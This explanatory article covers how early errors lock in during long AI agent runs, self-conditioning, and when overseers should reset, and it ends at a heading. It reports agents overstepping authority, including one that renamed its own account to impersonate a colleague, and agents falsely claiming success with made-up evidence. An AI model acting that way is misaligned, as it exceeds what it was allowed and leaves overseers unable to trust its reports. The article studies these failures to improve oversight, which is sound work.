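# Early errors that persist in long AI agent runs, and when an overseer should force a reset

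## Long agent runs and how an early error becomes locked in

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by choosing an action, seeing the result and choosing the next action. The software around the model, called the harness, builds the model's input, runs the tools the model calls, and can stop or restart the work. The ordered record of one attempt, including its reasoning, actions and observations, is called a trajectory or a run. A run can be a few web searches and an answer, or hundreds of steps in which the agent repairs a software project or fills in a company's accounts.

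In a typical failure of a long run, the agent makes a mistake early, later steps rely on it, and no later step corrects it. This persistence is called lock-in. In self-recovery, the agent repairs the error through its own later steps. If it doesn't, an overseer may step in. The overseer can be a simple rule, a trained monitor, another model or a person watching the run. Its most drastic tool is a reset, which discards some or all of what the run has built up. Deciding when to reset is hard because the overseer has access only to the prefix, the part of the trajectory so far, and because a reset discards good work along with bad.

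### The agent loop

Each step of a run repeats the same cycle, which *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the folder the agent is working in, and the user's request, then sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message, which ends the turn, or a tool call, such as one to list the files in a directory. If it returns a tool call, the harness executes it, appends the call and its output to the prompt, and queries the model again. A single turn can include hundreds of tool calls.

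Codex sends the whole history with each query. At step 50, all the information the model has about the run is therefore in the text it receives, called the context. Most of the context records the model's own earlier steps.

Codex also keeps the earlier text intact so that each old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one, which lets the provider reuse the computation from the previous query. When a user changes the working directory midway, Codex appends a message announcing the change and leaves the outdated one in place. If a harness went back and deleted a mistaken step, the provider would have to recompute the text that followed it.

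The main exception is compaction. Every model has a context window, the maximum amount of text it can handle in one query. Once the conversation passes a set size, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items that represents what has happened. This frees space but doesn't correct errors. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, warn of summaries that turn "not checked" into "verified", which would leave the agent more confident in a mistake than before.

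### Where an error persists

Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, write the loop as three equations. At step $t$ the agent has a context $c_t$, and its environment (files, databases, user accounts) is in a state $s_t$. The model $\pi$ draws a decision $u_t$ from the context alone:

$$u_t \sim \pi(c_t)$$

The decision changes the environment, by a transition $T$, and produces an observation $o_{t+1}$:

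$$(s_{t+1}, o_{t+1}) = T(s_t, u_t)$$

An update $U$ then adds the decision and the observation to the context:

$$c_{t+1} = U(c_t, u_t, o_{t+1})$$

The state $s_t$ does not appear in the first equation: the model acts on what its context contains about the environment, right or wrong.

Suppose decision $u_k$ is a mistake. It enters the context $c_{k+1}$ and may change the state $s_{k+1}$. Every later decision is based on a context built from $c_{k+1}$. An agent that notices the mistake can only append corrective actions, which may not fully reverse the damage.

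An error can also persist in only the context or only the environment. A tool call with a misspelt argument may fail without changing the environment, but the call and its error message stay in the context for later decisions. *The Cost of Failure* (2026) starts from this observation. Conversely, if an agent deletes a file it needs, editing the context will not bring the file back.

The terms "fault", "error" and "failure" come from earlier work on fault-tolerant computers. Wang and colleagues define a fault as a candidate cause of an error, an error as a deviation in state, and a failure as a violation of what the system was supposed to deliver. An agent that sends a malformed call, reads the error message and sends a correct call has made an error and recovered from it. A run can finish its task and still fail if the agent did something it had no authority to do along the way.

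*PIVOT* (2026) measures lock-in on travel-planning tasks. It keeps the first $k$ steps of a failed run, discards the rest and resumes from there. The last $k$ from which resuming still succeeds marks the point where the error locked in. The method could label 20 cases. The error locked in partway through the run in 14 of them, at the first step in four, and at the last step in two. Errors tended to surface late. A rule-based check found a conflict in 27 of 112 failed runs, and in all 27 the wrong value first appeared when the agent assembled the final plan, although it had retrieved the correct value earlier. Twenty cases from one kind of task are weak evidence for the exact proportions. The gap in timing is more useful to an overseer, because it suggests that a run may be unrecoverable for some time before anything looks wrong.

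### The renamed account

One released run shows the whole process, from the first misstep to the end. In *The Agent Company*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2024) built a simulated software firm with its own code host, file store and chat system, where language models play the colleagues. The agent's task in this run was to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the address of a code repository, then clone (copy) the repository and start a server. The agent ran on Amazon Nova Pro and had an administrator's login to the company chat. Wang and colleagues reconstructed its steps from the log.

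The agent's second browser action opened the user administration page. Seven actions later, it had changed the name and username of its own account to "Alex Turner", so the directory listed two people of that name. It guessed a web address for the repository and another for the company wiki, and ran two web searches, but none of these worked. It then opened a direct message to a different colleague, Mike Chen, and wrote, "Hi Alex, could you please provide me with the repository URL". It answered all 81 later prompts to continue by reporting that it was waiting for Alex Turner. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing cloned and the account still under its false name.

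Xu and colleagues briefly mention the episode under the heading "Deceiving oneself", as an example of an agent inventing a shortcut around the hard part of a task. They say the agent renamed another user, but Wang and colleagues say, based on the log, that it renamed itself.

Most of these steps look unremarkable on their own. Guessing an address takes little effort, the message is polite and to the point, and it is normal to wait after asking a colleague a question. The renaming was out of bounds because nothing in the task authorised changes to the user directory, but it deleted nothing and broke nothing the agent needed. In 98 actions, the agent changed the shared system only twice, through the renaming and the misdirected message.

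The damage came from how later steps built on the error. Once the context said that Alex had received a question, each further turn of waiting made sense given that belief, and each turn restated it. Evidence against the belief was visible in the duplicate directory entry and the header of the conversation with Mike Chen, but the agent acted on neither. An overseer scoring the steps one at a time might have objected to the renaming but found little wrong with the next 81 turns, at least until their number became suspicious.

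Nova Pro is a weak model by present standards, and a single run doesn't show how often current agents get stuck like this. The case is useful because every step that led the agent to get stuck is visible.

### What a reset restores

A reset can act on the context, the environment or both. In the renamed-account run, clearing only the context would remove the belief about Alex, but the agent would resume work in a company whose user directory lists two Alex Turners, one of them the agent itself. If the overseer restored only the directory, the agent would probably go on waiting. Undoing the whole mistake takes both, and even then a message already sent to a real colleague would stay sent.

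Coding tools already offer this choice. The rewind menu in Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, can restore the conversation and leave the current files alone, restore the files and keep the conversation, or restore both. Rewinding undoes edits that the agent made with its file-editing tools, but not changes it made through shell commands, and usually not edits by subagents (helper agents that the main one starts). The system that Zhuang and colleagues built saves the pair $(c_t, s_t)$ at every decision, so that it can return context and environment to the same moment. It covers only the agent's workspace folder and cannot undo network requests or calls to outside services.

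A rollback returns the agent, its environment or both to an earlier point in the same run. A restart ends the run and begins the task again with a fresh context, and a cold restart carries nothing over from the stopped run, not even a note on what went wrong. A fresh context does not by itself reset the environment, which is why Wang and colleagues judge that a checkpoint of the agent's own state would not have repaired the renamed-account run. They point instead to a rule against writing to the directory, a check that each message goes to the person it addresses, and a limit on identical waiting turns, after which the agent must escalate.

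### The arithmetic of long tasks

The simplest model of a long task treats every step as an independent draw. If the agent gets each step right with the same probability $p$, and if any error sinks the task, it succeeds over $t$ steps with probability $p^t$. Setting $p^t$ equal to a chosen success rate $s$ and taking logarithms gives the length of task that the agent completes with that probability:

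$$H_s = \frac{\ln(s)}{\ln(p)}$$

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, call this the horizon length. Some values:

| Accuracy per step, $p$ | Steps at $s = 0.5$ | Steps at $s = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 1.0 |
| 0.99 | 69.0 | 10.5 |
| 0.999 | 692.8 | 105.3 |

An agent that is right 99% of the time at each step has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. At 99.9%, it has an even chance of completing about 693. When the per-step accuracy $p$ is close to 1, the length at even odds is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so cutting the error rate tenfold makes that length about ten times longer. Sinha and colleagues conclude from this that an improvement that looks trivial on a test of single steps can greatly increase the length of task an agent can finish. But if the agent must succeed nine times in ten, 99% accuracy is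 enough for only about 10 steps, as the right-hand column shows.

The $t$ in the formula counts the steps that the task requires, but a run can be much longer. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) defines a task's intrinsic horizon as the fewest effective actions an optimal policy would need to complete it. By the paper's count, finding and buying a pair of headphones online takes eight. Under this definition, a simple task is still short even if an agent spends 50 actions on it because it keeps failing at one part. Similarly, the 81 waiting turns made the renamed-account run longer without adding to the steps the task required.

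The model rests on two assumptions, which Sinha and colleagues state openly and adopt only for illustration. One is that accuracy stays constant and does not depend on what came before. The other is that the agent never repairs an error. Wang, Wen and colleagues treat $p^t$ as no more than a baseline, and replace it with a form that drops both. Let $\lambda_t$ be the probability that the run fails at step $t$, given that it has not failed before. The probability of getting through $N$ steps is then

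$$S_N = \prod_{t=1}^{N} (1 - \lambda_t)$$

and the practical question becomes how $\lambda_t$ moves with the history of the run. Errors that breed errors push it up. Repair brings it back down. The two assumptions also interact: as long as any error is fatal, nothing that happens after the first one can change the outcome, so a loss of accuracy following a mistake only matters for an agent that had some chance of recovering.

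Wang, Wen and colleagues illustrate the value of being able to repair errors with a small model. A run is clean, contaminated by an error, or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability 0.03, and a contaminated run fails irreversibly with probability 0.05. Without repair, about one run in ten has avoided failure after 100 steps. If a contaminated run also has a 0.25 chance per step of becoming clean again, about six in ten have. The numbers are invented, but both cases use the same contamination rate, so the whole gain comes from repair. Under $p^t$, the renamed-account run counts as failed from the renaming onward, around the ninth browser action. In fact, the real Alex Turner was still in the directory, and the agent could have written to him on any of the 81 turns it spent waiting. Whether accuracy is constant and how often agents repair their errors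 have to be measured.

Researchers describe two ways an early error can become locked in. Errors in the run's record can make further errors more likely, which Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. The agent can also adopt a wrong belief early and never revise it, a pattern that Wang, Wen and colleagues report in most of the 95 failed runs they studied. The four remedies are letting the agent repair itself, returning to an earlier state, starting afresh, and correcting the agent or taking over from outside. The choice depends on whether an overseer can recognise a failing run in time, and on when a fresh start is worth more than continuing.

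## The view that mistakes in the context breed more mistakes

The idea behind self-conditioning is older than language-model agents and goes back to research on programs that learn by copying an expert.

### Learning from good histories

In a typical imitation learning experiment, researchers record what an expert driver sees and how the driver steers, then train a classifier to predict the steering from the view. When the classifier drives, a small error takes the car towards the edge of the track, where the expert never went. The training data contain no example of how to get back, so the next error becomes more likely.

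Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Let $\epsilon$ be the learner's error rate in the situations the expert meets, and $T$ the number of steps. If past errors made no difference, the learner would make about $T\epsilon$ mistakes. Because its own actions decide what it sees next, the expected number can grow as fast as

$$T^2\epsilon$$

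At each of the $T$ steps there is a chance of about $\epsilon$ of leaving the expert's path, and in the worst case every remaining step, up to $T$ of them, then goes wrong. Doubling the length of the task quadruples the bound. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example in which a learner predicts each item of a sequence from the one before, and its expected number of mistakes is

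$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{1-(1-2\epsilon)^{t}}{2}$$

Each term of the sum is the chance of a mistake at step $t$, which rises towards one half as $t$ grows. With a 1% error rate and 100 steps, the sum is about 29 expected mistakes, compared with one if errors were independent.

Their remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It trains a first policy on the expert's runs, then lets that policy act and asks the expert for the right action in each situation the policy reached. It adds those answers to the training data, retrains the learner on everything collected so far, and repeats the cycle. This gives the learner examples of how to act after its own mistakes.

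DAgger guarantees that the learner's extra cost is at most about $uT\epsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, $u$ is a small constant and the extra cost grows only in proportion to the task length $T$. But $u$ can be as large as $T$ when a single wrong action can spoil everything that follows, and the extra cost can then grow quadratically again. The harm from compounding errors therefore depends both on how the learner behaves after a mistake and on whether anyone could still undo it.

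Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, described the same gap in text generation and named it exposure bias. During training, a language model predicts each word from the correct preceding words. When it generates text, it predicts from its own earlier words, and one bad choice leads to sequences that were not in its training data. A simple fix is to mix the model's own words into the training input while keeping the original text as the target, but the input and target can become misaligned. If the original is "I took a long walk" and the model has produced "I took a walk", the next target word is "walk" again, so the model learns to repeat it. Ranzato and colleagues instead began with ordinary training, gradually let the model generate more of each sequence itself, and scored the finished output.

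Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, showed the effect in chat models. They wrote 1,500 yes-or-no questions that a model cannot reliably answer in one step, such as whether a given number is prime. ChatGPT and GPT-4 nearly always began with "Yes" or "No" and then justified that answer. Asked whether 9677 is prime, which it is, GPT-4 said no and gave the factorisation 13 × 745 (which is 9685). In a new session, GPT-4 correctly said that 13 is not a factor of 9677. ChatGPT recognised 67% of its own false justifications as wrong when shown them separately, and GPT-4 recognised 87%.

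Those figures rule out ignorance as the explanation for most of the false justifications. The models could tell that the claims were false, but produced them anyway to stay consistent with an earlier word in the context. When Zhang and colleagues asked the models to think step by step before answering, accuracy rose sharply. But in about 95% of the cases where GPT-4 still got the answer wrong, it had snowballed from an error in its reasoning.

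In each of these settings, a predictor that learned from good histories has to continue from bad ones. It may do badly because the history is unfamiliar, like the edge of the track, and it has learned nothing useful about it. Or it may continue the pattern of mistakes, since text with mistakes in it often goes on to contain more. Practice with off-course situations should help if the problem is unfamiliarity. If the problem is pattern-following, a better predictor could be more prone to it, and the best-known experiment on self-conditioning found signs of this.

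### The running-sum experiment

Sinha and colleagues wanted a task so easy that any decline would have to come from its length, so they used one that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In the basic version, the model receives one word per turn, looks up its number, adds it to the running total and replies with the new total. If the first two words are "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), the correct replies are 88 and then 57.

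They tested open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, from 4 to 32 billion parameters, without letting them reason before answering. All but the smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. By turn 15, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having got every total right. The models were nearly flawless when they only had to look up numbers or add two of them, so the difficulty was in keeping a running total while doing both.

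Sinha and colleagues scored each turn by whether the model had correctly updated its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an error carried forward did not count as a new one. Accuracy per turn still fell over the run. The two possible causes were the growing length of the context, which is known to hurt performance by itself, and the errors in it.

The researchers separated the effect of context length from the effect of earlier errors by replacing the model's previous answers with artificial ones in the same format. They chose what share of these would be wrong and measured accuracy at turn 100. If accuracy with an error-free history is lower at turn 100 than at turn 1, the length of the context caused the drop. Any further drop as the share of wrong answers rises must come from the errors.

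Both effects appeared, but model size influenced them differently. With a flawless history, larger models did better at turn 100, and the largest ones tested (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, all above 200 billion parameters) were close to perfect. Yet the accuracy of these models fell steadily as the share of injected errors rose. Sinha and colleagues report that this effect of injected errors grows with model size, and suggest a link with in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt. Wrong totals in the history also act as examples, which larger models are better at following.

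This is good causal evidence because the experimenters set the errors themselves. In ordinary runs, a hard task could cause both early and late errors. But the design leaves out feedback that agents often get, such as an error message or a failed test, showing that an earlier answer was wrong. The models also had to answer immediately, which turned out to matter a great deal.

### Models that reason first

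Thinking models are trained by reinforcement learning to write out their reasoning before they answer. When Sinha and colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen3 models with thinking switched on, accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable no matter how many of the earlier answers were wrong, even when all of them were.

Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations for this protection. Reinforcement learning rewards success at the task, which may weaken the model's habit of continuing a text in the most likely way. Alternatively, the protection may arise because the software removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model works out each turn from scratch. In the reasoning they inspected, the models did not refer back to their earlier answers.

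Writing out the steps is apparently not enough by itself. Gemma3 models reasoned only because they were prompted to, and they still did worse as injected errors increased. That comparison doesn't settle which explanation is right, because the two families differed both in their training and in what their histories contained. Sinha and colleagues had to leave Gemma3's earlier reasoning in the history, since the models stopped reasoning without it.

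If the protection comes from training, it should carry over to other tasks, but if it comes from ignoring earlier answers, it may not. In the running-sum task, every word supplied so far is still in the context, so a model can recompute the total without relying on its earlier answers. An agent halfway through a software repair, however, relies on its own record to know what it has already changed and why, and it will inspect the files again only if something prompts it to.

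Sinha and colleagues also tried three simpler fixes. The first was to tell the model to recheck its previous total at every turn. Gemma3 models improved early on, but the extra text filled their context windows sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models barely improved and sometimes made arithmetic errors during the recheck.

A sliding window, which keeps only the most recent turns in the context, worked much better. Gemma3 12B stayed accurate for longer with shorter windows. A sliding window suits the running-sum task unusually well, because the next total depends only on the last total and the new word. But a debugging agent that kept only its last few steps might lose the finding that explained the bug. Sampling several answers per turn and taking the majority helped only marginally.

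### Conversations that take a wrong turn

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, studied a more natural setting, in which a user reveals a request bit by bit. They split each of 600 complete instructions into fragments, for tasks such as writing code, querying a database or solving a word problem. In one conversation, the user first asks "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" and only later says how fast Jay makes snowballs, how many he wants and how quickly they melt. A second language model played the user and revealed at most one fragment per turn.

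Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, scores were on average 39% lower when the instruction arrived in fragments over several messages than when it was given all at once. Models that received all the fragments in a single message kept about 95% of their original performance, so breaking up the instruction accounts for little of the drop by itself.

Most of the loss was in reliability. Laban and colleagues ran every instruction ten times per setting. They took the 90th-percentile score as the model's aptitude and the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles as its unreliability. Aptitude fell by 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%. The same model could do well on a task in one conversation and fail badly on it in another. Setting the sampling temperature to zero, which removes most of the randomness, did little to prevent this variation.

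The paper attributes the failures to models proposing full solutions too early, filling gaps with assumptions, writing at length, and relying too heavily on their own earlier attempts. Some of this reflects difficulty with incomplete requests rather than with errors in the context. One additional test comes closer to isolating the effect of the conversation history. At the end of a fragmented conversation, the simulated user restated every fragment in one message and the model tried again. GPT-4o's score rose from 59.1 to 76.6, still below the 90.9 it scored when a single opening message contained all the fragments. The model had the same information in both cases, so the remaining 14-point gap is probably due to the earlier conversation. For GPT-4o mini, the gap was 18 points.

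The two reasoning models in the study, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, deteriorated about as much as the others, whereas the Qwen3 thinking models stayed stable in the running-sum task. A difference between the tasks could explain this. Each turn of the running-sum task contains everything needed to answer it. In a fragmented conversation, the model's early answer contains guesses about things the user has not yet said, and the model can later mistake those guesses for requirements. Reasoning models also wrote answers about a third longer than the rest, and Laban and colleagues found that longer answers tend to contain more assumptions. Reasoning before each reply may stop a model from imitating its past errors but still leave it relying on a bad premise.

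The models in this study date from 2025 or earlier, and the users were simulated. The effect also depends on the task. Translating a document a few sentences at a time caused no loss, because each batch can be translated more or less on its own.

Later work on conversations also finds that a model's own replies are a large part of the problem. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) attributes between 70% and 90% of errors in multi-turn conversations to mistakes carried over from the model's earlier replies, sometimes after the user had explicitly corrected them. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) tested four models on real conversations and found that replacing all of a model's past replies with one-sentence summaries often left the quality of its answers about the same, with roughly an eighth of the context. One reason is that 36.4% of user messages were self-contained. Long agent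 runs have few steps of that kind, so the result probably overstates how well dropping history would work in them.

### Copied calls and inherited values

These studies show that a bad history does harm, but not which part of it is responsible. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) examines the smallest possible case, a single failed tool call that stays in the context with its error message. All six small models tested became more likely to choose the failed call again, although the error message should have made them less likely to. Among four candidate actions, the probability of the failed call rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it.

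Gumaan then swapped the error message for a neutral acknowledgement that did not reveal whether the call had worked. Most of the effect remained. About 83% of the effect came from the presence of the call's text, which the model tends to copy, and little came from the error message's meaning. This suggests changing how the harness records a failure. Replacing the exact call with a description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect, while an instruction not to repeat the call had no such benefit. Deleting the failed step led to the most repetition, because it restored the context that had produced the mistake.

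These models have at most 1.7 billion parameters, and the copying term was smaller in the larger ones, so the results are weak evidence about a large agent. The point about deletion may apply more generally, since a model that sees the same context again will tend to act the same way unless random sampling leads it to a different action.

A wrong value can also persist without causing new errors. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, gave Qwen3-8B, with thinking switched off, a 400-step bookkeeping task. For each record, the model had to write a running count, a code, the sum of two numbers and a copied token, and flag any code it had seen before. Left alone, it made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then raised the count by ten in one of the model's past lines, from step 100 or soon after. In all 20 runs, the model's count was still exactly ten too high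 16 to 20 steps later.

The model added one correctly each time, so the scoring rule of the running-sum experiment would count each later step as right. The error in the corrupted counter persisted because each step started from the wrong value left by the one before, and the error rate did not rise. An overseer who watches for a growing number of mistakes would miss this error.

A reminder of the true count before every message brought all 20 runs back into line, usually within one step. Serval also tested reminders under harsher conditions, inserting a block of irrelevant text before each record:

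| Text added before each record | Runs with a counting error, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Irrelevant block | 15 |
| Irrelevant block and neutral filler | 19 |
| Irrelevant block and the true count | 0 |

A single reminder, given just after the first error, was much less dependable. Of the 15 runs that received one, four recovered and stayed correct, four recovered and later relapsed, and five never recovered. The other two recovered only briefly or ended too soon to judge. Where the reminder failed, the model continued from its own last value. The experiment used one synthetic task and one small model, and the reminders came from software that always had the right answer. Still, the results are a reason to doubt that a single corrective note will outweigh a long record that contradicts it.

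Serval's data also suggest that earlier errors may not explain everything that goes wrong late in a run. The model got worse at spotting repeated codes after step 200. When Serval counted only steps with no earlier error of any kind, the error rate on one machine still rose, from 3 errors in 2,682 steps to 5 in 385. The counts are tiny, but errors in the history cannot have caused that rise.

### Agents acting in an environment

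Sinha and colleagues looked for self-conditioning in realistic agent tasks by searching other researchers' annotations of failed runs for cases where the agent repeated its mistakes until it failed. They estimate that this describes roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (questions that need research and tools), 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based world) and 33% on WebShop (online shopping).

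They warn that judging whether a step was correct is subjective in such tasks, which is why they used an artificial one. Self-conditioning would also not be the only possible cause of repetition in a failed run. An agent would repeat itself if it were unable to do the task or had a false belief about where an object is. Without a comparison run that has the same task and a clean history, the percentages are best read as an upper limit on how often self-conditioning was responsible.

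Gumaan cites an analysis by Yang (2026) of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, which estimated that the error rate was 7.1 times higher when a failed attempt was still in the context. The estimate comes from fitting a model to outcomes, so it is better evidence of the size of the gap than of its cause.

Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) come closest to a controlled test on recent models in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*. They point out that the evidence for self-conditioning comes from injected histories with no external environment. Correcting the history in the running-sum task also removes the error, because the error exists nowhere else. An agent's mistake may remain in a file or database after someone corrects the history.

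They used a task in which the agent fills a grid, such as a weekly plan, by querying tools and committing a value to each square. They froze 319 runs at a point where the agent had committed a wrong value. They then edited the history, restored the environment exactly, and let GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue. They measured the share of the next few unfinished squares, usually including the wrong one, that ended up correct.

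In one version, the researchers rewrote the history so that the agent appeared to have committed the correct value, while the grid still held the wrong one. The share of correct squares fell from 50% to 44%, though it should have risen if seeing errors were the main source of harm. In another version, they left the error visible and added a truthful note that named it and gave the correct value. That raised the share to 66%, compared with 51% for a neutral note of the same length.

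One plausible reading is that the agent uses the history as a list of what remains to be done, so a falsely clean history hides the square that needs fixing. Pakhomov and colleagues leave open the possibility that the note instead worked better because it came as a user message. Either way, the lesson for an overseer is that a visible error can be useful evidence. Falsely clean histories also arise unprompted. The agent declared the task finished in 1,074 of the runs from which Pakhomov and colleagues drew their cases. In 393 of these, the environment held a wrong value that the agent's log recorded as successfully set.

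This experiment doesn't refute self-conditioning. A different model had produced each history, so the agents were not continuing from their own mistakes, and each history contained at least one known wrong value rather than a long series of errors. The experiment does show that removing errors from the context, though good advice for the running-sum task, can backfire when the agent acts on something outside its context.

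An error that the agent has already repaired may even help. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents that had recovered from one error later recovered from 76.0% of errors of the same type, but only 47.5% of errors of a different type. A history that includes both the mistake and its repair gives the agent a useful example to follow. The artificial histories in the running-sum experiment contained no such examples.

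### What a rising error rate costs

An invented example shows when self-conditioning changes the outcome of a run. Suppose an agent has to take 100 steps. At a constant error rate of 1%, it makes 1.0 errors on average. Now suppose that the rate is 1% until the first error and 5% from then on. The chance that the agent is still error-free before step $t$ is $0.99^{t-1}$, and these chances add up to about 63.4 over the run. So the agent takes 63.4 steps on average at the low rate and 36.6 at the high one:

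$$0.01 \times 63.4 + 0.05 \times 36.6 \approx 2.5$$

The expected number of errors is about two and a half times higher, but the chance of a flawless run is $0.99^{100}$, or 37%, in both cases. The success rate is therefore the same if any error is fatal.

The picture changes if the run can survive a few errors, either because they are harmless or because the agent repairs them:

| Errors the run can survive | Success at a constant 1% | Success at 1%, then 5% |
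|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 37% |
| 1 | 74% | 46% |
| 2 | 92% | 56% |

An agent that can survive two errors succeeds 92% of the time at the constant rate, but only 56% of the time with self-conditioning. Self-conditioning removes most of the benefit of being able to survive errors because it makes errors cluster. The loss is therefore greatest in the kind of task where people give agents tests, error messages and chances to retry.

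Clustering also makes failing runs easier to spot for an overseer who can see errors as they happen. Among runs with at least one error, the average number of errors is about 3.9 with self-conditioning and 1.6 without it. The overseer would still miss an inherited mistake like Serval's corrupted counter.

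## The view that one early wrong belief is never revised

In the bookkeeping experiment, a single corrupted count made the later counts wrong, although the model kept adding correctly. The rival account of lock-in holds that long runs usually fail in this way, because the agent adopts a wrong plan, fact or diagnosis early, builds on it and never goes back to check it. On this account, the run fails whether the agent's rate of new errors rises, falls or stays flat.

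On this view, the error that causes a run to fail occurs early, and the agent leaves it uncorrected even when it has the information to correct it. Researchers can check both claims against records of real runs.

### When coding agents go wrong

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) draws on 3,843 runs on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing terminal commands. The runs covered seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, each under three harnesses. To compare all 21 combinations fairly, the researchers kept only the 89 tasks that every combination had attempted. This left 1,794 usable runs, of which 1,184 were failures. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people independently reviewed each failed run and settled the final labels.

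The annotators marked three points in each failed run. The decisive error is the one that determined the failure, and it may not be the first error. Lock-in is the point after which the agent makes no successful correction. The third point is the first visible sign of trouble, if there was one.

| Point in a failed run | Median step |
|---|---|
| Decisive error | 7 |
| Lock-in | about 12 |
| First visible sign | about 16 |
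| End of the run | 27 |

Runs usually had less time to recover than the table suggests. The median gap between the decisive error and lock-in, measured within each run, was one step. About 39% of the runs locked in immediately, while 239 runs stayed recoverable for more than ten steps.

In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2, its command to enter the repository's folder failed without printing anything. The agent assumed the command had worked and wrote every page in the wrong folder. The annotators placed lock-in at step 6, and the first error message came at step 23, when the agent tried to save its work to the repository. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that lock-in means only that the agent was not observed to recover. Nothing in the environment had made the mistake permanent by step 6, since the files could still be moved, so an overseer might have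 rescued the run well after that.

The causes fit the wrong-belief account fairly well. In 57.9% of failed runs, the agent had the information it needed to avoid the decisive error, but ignored, forgot or misread it. This was the leading broad cause in all 21 combinations, with a share between 44% and 80%. The most common specific cause, at 30.7%, was acting on an unverified assumption. One agent read "sudo: not found", which means a program for running commands as administrator is not installed, and concluded that it lacked permission to do the task. Missing knowledge or skill explained 32.8% of decisive errors, and obstacles in the environment explained most of the rest.

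After lock-in, only 18% of the agents stopped soon. Another 24% noticed a problem but misdiagnosed it, and spent a median of 21 further steps repairing the wrong thing. These repairs accounted for 39% of all steps taken after lock-in. In 26% of failed runs, the agent claimed success based on made-up evidence, usually from lock-in onwards.

Of the successful runs, 71% contained at least one error that the agent recovered from. Signs of error appeared about equally often in successful and failed runs (74% and 72%). But agents responded to at least one such sign in 92% of the successful runs, compared with 37% of the failed runs before lock-in. This comparison supports the account more strongly than the timings do, because annotators who look for an uncorrected error in a failed run will always find one. The comparison is still observational, and a hard task could both produce confusing signals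 and cause the failure.

### Irreversible or merely more frequent?

Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* that long runs fail because agents rarely notice or reverse their first mistake, not because they make more mistakes. The evidence comes from 2,518 runs, of which 1,851 were terminal tasks, 565 were software repairs and 102 were bioinformatics analyses. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run, defined as a decision that was wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time and that led away from any path to a solution.

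Of the runs with a first mistake, 69.5% never solved the task. In 38.5%, the agent's later reasoning showed no sign that it had noticed the mistake. Reasoning and planning faults made up 46% of first mistakes but 35% of all mistakes. Faulty actions made up 24% of first mistakes and 45% of all mistakes. Many of the invalid commands late in a run were therefore probably caused by an earlier misjudgement.

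The same data also show errors clustering:

| Task type | Next step wrong after a correct step | Next step wrong after a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Software repair | 3.0% | 40.4% |
| Terminal tasks | 5.3% | 58.1% |

After a wrong step, the next one was 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong. Self-conditioning would produce this pattern, but so would an inherited wrong belief, because every action that builds on the belief leads away from a solution and so counts as wrong. The running-sum experiment avoided this ambiguity by counting a correct addition to a wrong total as correct. Differences between tasks could also inflate the ratio, since a hard task will have more wrong steps throughout.

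Rahman and colleagues had a judge model classify each mistake as fresh or as a consequence of an earlier one. The share of fresh mistakes fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last. This supports the view that early mistakes cause later ones, but the total number of mistakes rose over the run, so fresh mistakes may not have become rarer. The evidence isn't enough to show that the frequency of mistakes is not the problem.

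The results also fit poorly with the emphasis on noticing. In software repair, agents recovered from 76% of first mistakes whether or not they noticed them. On terminal tasks, they recovered from 18% when they noticed and 16% when they didn't. The type of task made a much larger difference, probably because software repair tasks come with tests that show whether a fix works.

About 43% of the failed runs had no single decisive mistake. They went wrong gradually, so one early error does not explain them.

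The posted paper still contains unfilled placeholders and describes its findings on recovery and noticing as directional. Many of its terminal runs come from CodeTracer, the public collection that supplied 71.4% of the runs in *Failure as a Process*, so the two studies' agreement about early mistakes is not an independent replication.

### Finding the first mistake

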